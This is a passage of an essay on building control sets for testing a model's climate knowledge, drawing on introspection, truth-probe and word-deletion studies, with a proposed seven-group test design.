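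The most useful baseline for a climate-specialist model is a generalist model that differs from it only in climate knowledge. A baseline that gives every sentence the same label is too easy to beat.

### Control questions need some uncertainty

Research on introspection has also used unrelated yes-or-no questions as controls. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models made by Anthropic, his employer. He added a pattern representing a concept such as "dust" to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

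The injection might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also have said "yes" because that answer let it mention the concept. When Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", the detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, about the same as before.

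Later studies used harder questions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2% on questions whose answer is always "yes" or always "no". On factual questions that the model often got wrong, the change reached 25.8%, compared with a maximum of 39.1% on the introspection questions. In several conditions, the probability changed more on these factual questions than on the introspection questions. The researchers conclude that their controls rule out simple explanations but are not conclusive.

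A bias toward "yes" can go unnoticed on easy questions but be obvious on questions where the model is uncertain. Suppose that an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by five on every question. If the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.01%, the probability rises to about 0.05%, which nobody would notice. If it starts at 50%, it rises to 83%. Lindsey's unrelated questions could therefore have missed this kind of bias if they were very easy for the model. The same is true of the easy general claims in the climate control, which is another reason to add some harder ones.

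*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes further controls to check for a "yes" bias that might arise only in the injection set-up. The researchers found that the test was highly sensitive to the prompt, but they still found some evidence of introspection that the controls could not explain. They also changed their interpretation of one control between versions of the paper, after deciding that their first analysis was incomplete.

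### False climate statements with the same wording

An evaluator needs false statements about the climate to tell the generalist from the specialist. The best ones differ from a true statement in a single detail. For example, the IPCC has high confidence that marine heatwaves have roughly doubled in frequency since the 1980s. Changing "doubled" to "halved" keeps the subject, the length and the hedge "roughly", so a model that judges by hedges should give both versions the same label.

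This treatment works only for statements with "high" or "very high" confidence. If experts have low confidence in a finding because the evidence is thin, they usually have little confidence in its opposite either. A climate scientist should check each altered statement, since a small change can produce a statement that is true or impossible to judge.

The pairs should also include findings that go against a layperson's expectations. Someone who knows only that climate news is usually bad would choose "doubled" over "halved". The same person might accept that tropical cyclones of all strengths have become more frequent over the past century, but the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in their frequency.

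Researchers who study probes have worked with matched statements for several years. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from a model's activations whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used sets with a fixed template, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and made a negated twin of each statement by inserting "not". They explain why earlier probes, trained only on statements without a negation, failed on the twins. They approximate a model's activations, a, as:

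a ≈ μ + τg + τph

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations change along two directions, g and h. In affirmative statements p is always +1, so both directions separate true from false, and training a probe on these statements alone does not favor g. In negated statements p is −1, so h ranks false statements above true ones. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was close to 1 for g on both kinds of statement. For h, it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

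If a control set contains only general facts, general knowledge and climate knowledge predict the same label for every sentence, so one cannot tell from the results which explanation is right. A training set made only of affirmative statements has the same defect.

Evaluators can check whether their matching has worked by training a classifier on the words alone, which should then score close to 0.5. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this check to sets of true and false statements from probe research, and the classifier scored close to 0.5 on most of them. It scored 0.49 when trained on statements such as "X is larger than Y" and "X is smaller than Y" and tested on Spanish translations. Two published probes scored 0.97 on the same test, so wording cannot account for their success there.

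In the same check, a classifier trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, presumably because the numbers that had gone with true statements now went with false ones. The published probe for a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.07, which suggests that it had learned something similar.

### Climate statements about invented places

Matched statements can also be ones that no model can know to be true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* has three sets of statements built from fixed templates, about cities, medicines and word meanings. One statement is "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", in which both the drug and the disease are invented.

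The study tests 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented statements confidently as true or false, even though they could leave a statement unclassified. Prompted models overused one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Probes also trained on invented statements did much better, so the models' activations seem to distinguish "false" from "unknown".

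The study's definitions would also help with a confidence task. A statement counts as true if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, as false if that knowledge gives its opposite enough support, and as neither if both fall short. In the climate scheme, "low" covers both false and neither. Testing sentences about invented places would show whether a model treats them differently from the real finding, for example by declining to label "Marine heatwaves off Staakess have doubled in frequency since the 1980s."

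### Sentences with words removed

Another approach is to delete the words that carry the subject matter and measure how much the score drops. Talman and colleagues did this in 2021 with sentence pairs from a collection called MNLI. A model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. BERT, an older and much smaller model, classified 83.74% of the original pairs correctly. With every noun removed from the test sentences, it still classified 69.80% correctly.

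BERT correctly labelled the pair "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" as a contradiction. Without nouns, the sentences have no identifiable topic, but "not all" and "every single" are enough to suggest the answer. Removing adverbs reduced accuracy by 11.33 points, nearly as much as removing nouns did, although the test contained more than four times as many nouns as adverbs.

ANLI, a collection of sentences that people wrote specifically to fool a model, was harder to solve without the nouns. Removing them from its first part reduced the accuracy of a stronger model, RoBERTa-Large, from 73.8% to 43.7%. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

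A model can score well after words are deleted even when the test is sound. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to eight language tasks. Removing the nouns from film reviews only reduced accuracy in classifying them as positive or negative from 94.61% to 87.27%. A fragment that still contains "unclassifiably awful" is obviously negative, and using that phrase is a fair way to do the task. A model can also guess some of the missing words. On another task, RoBERTa correctly predicted a missing noun in 34.1% of the original sentences and in 14.7% of those with all other nouns removed.

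Removing the nouns from the heatwave statement leaves "Marine have roughly doubled in since the", which a careful model should decline to label. If a model matches the experts about as often without the nouns as with them, most of its score comes from the remaining words.

The opposite deletion, removing hedges such as "likely" and "may", is harder to interpret. "Sea level may rise by two metres" and "Sea level will rise by two metres" are different claims, and experts would have different confidence in them, so a drop in accuracy could reflect the change in meaning.

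### Statements newer than the training data

New statements can test whether a model relies on remembered labels. In their 2025 paper, Lacombe and colleagues suggest using unpublished research, and the IPCC's next assessment will provide another large set of labelled findings. However, a model may do badly on a new finding because it has not seen the evidence behind it. The news articles in the introspection study did not have this problem, since choosing the next word in a news story mostly requires a general command of English.

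An evaluator can help tell whether a model is recalling sentences or lacks newer evidence by rewriting old findings in new words. "Heatwaves at sea now happen about twice as often as in the 1980s" rests on the same evidence as the IPCC's sentence and should get the same label. If accuracy falls sharply on rewritten statements that keep their hedges, the model was probably recalling sentences. If accuracy falls only on new findings, the model probably lacks the newer evidence.

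### A redesigned control set for the climate test

A control set for the climate test could combine these ideas in seven groups. The examples are only illustrative, and a specialist would have to check the climate ones.

| Group | Example | Expected response | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pairs | The Danube flows into the Black Sea / the Baltic Sea. | High / "low" | Constant or random labels |
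| Unverifiable pairs | The girl was nursed. / The crayon was nursed. | No label / "low" or no label | Plausibility |
| Climate pairs | Marine heatwaves have roughly doubled / halved in frequency since the 1980s. | High / "low" | General knowledge only |
| Falsehoods in report language | It is very likely that Lisbon is the capital of Norway. | "Low" | Hedges and tone |
| Invented places | Marine heatwaves off Staakess have doubled in frequency since the 1980s. | No label | Familiar phrasing |
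| Climate statements without nouns | Marine have roughly doubled in since the. | No label | Hedges and other remaining words |
| Rewritten climate statements | Heatwaves at sea now happen about twice as often as in the 1980s. | Same as the original | Recall of sentences |

With 100 examples in each group, the set would contain 1,000 sentences, about three times as many as the original. The three groups of pairs have two sentences per example, and the last two groups can reuse the true statements from the climate pairs. If the difference within a pair typically varies by about one level, 100 climate pairs would measure the average gap to within about 0.2 levels.

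The list omits satire because it would add little. Constant and random labellers already fail on the general pairs, and the falsehoods in report language test whether a model relies on an authoritative tone. These falsehoods also have clear truth values, which many satirical sentences lack.

All seven groups and the climate statements should share one prompt. It could ask how confident well-informed people would be in the statement, given the evidence, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

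The explanations that survive the original check now predict different results:

| Explanation | Climate pairs | Nouns removed | Invented places | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Small gap, mostly where the false version sounds odd | Mostly "low" | Labels like those for real places | Little change |
| General knowledge plus hedges | Gap near zero | Labels mostly unchanged | Labels like those for real places | Little change if the hedges stay |
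| Recall of IPCC sentences | Some gap, if the model notices the altered word | Accuracy falls | No consistent prediction | Accuracy falls |
| Climate knowledge | Gap of 2 or more | No label | No label | Little change |

Real models will probably mix these methods, so their results may fall between the rows. A model might draw on evidence about heatwaves and sea level but rely on hedges for energy policy. Reporting results for the climate pairs by topic would show this.

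Before testing a language model, the evaluator can give the set to answerers whose methods she knows: a program that always answers "high", one that picks at random, a keyword program like o3's, and a group of volunteers who know no climate science. The three programs should fail. The volunteers should pass the general pairs and do poorly on the climate pairs. If they do well on the climate pairs, common sense is enough to answer those pairs, and the evaluator needs harder ones.
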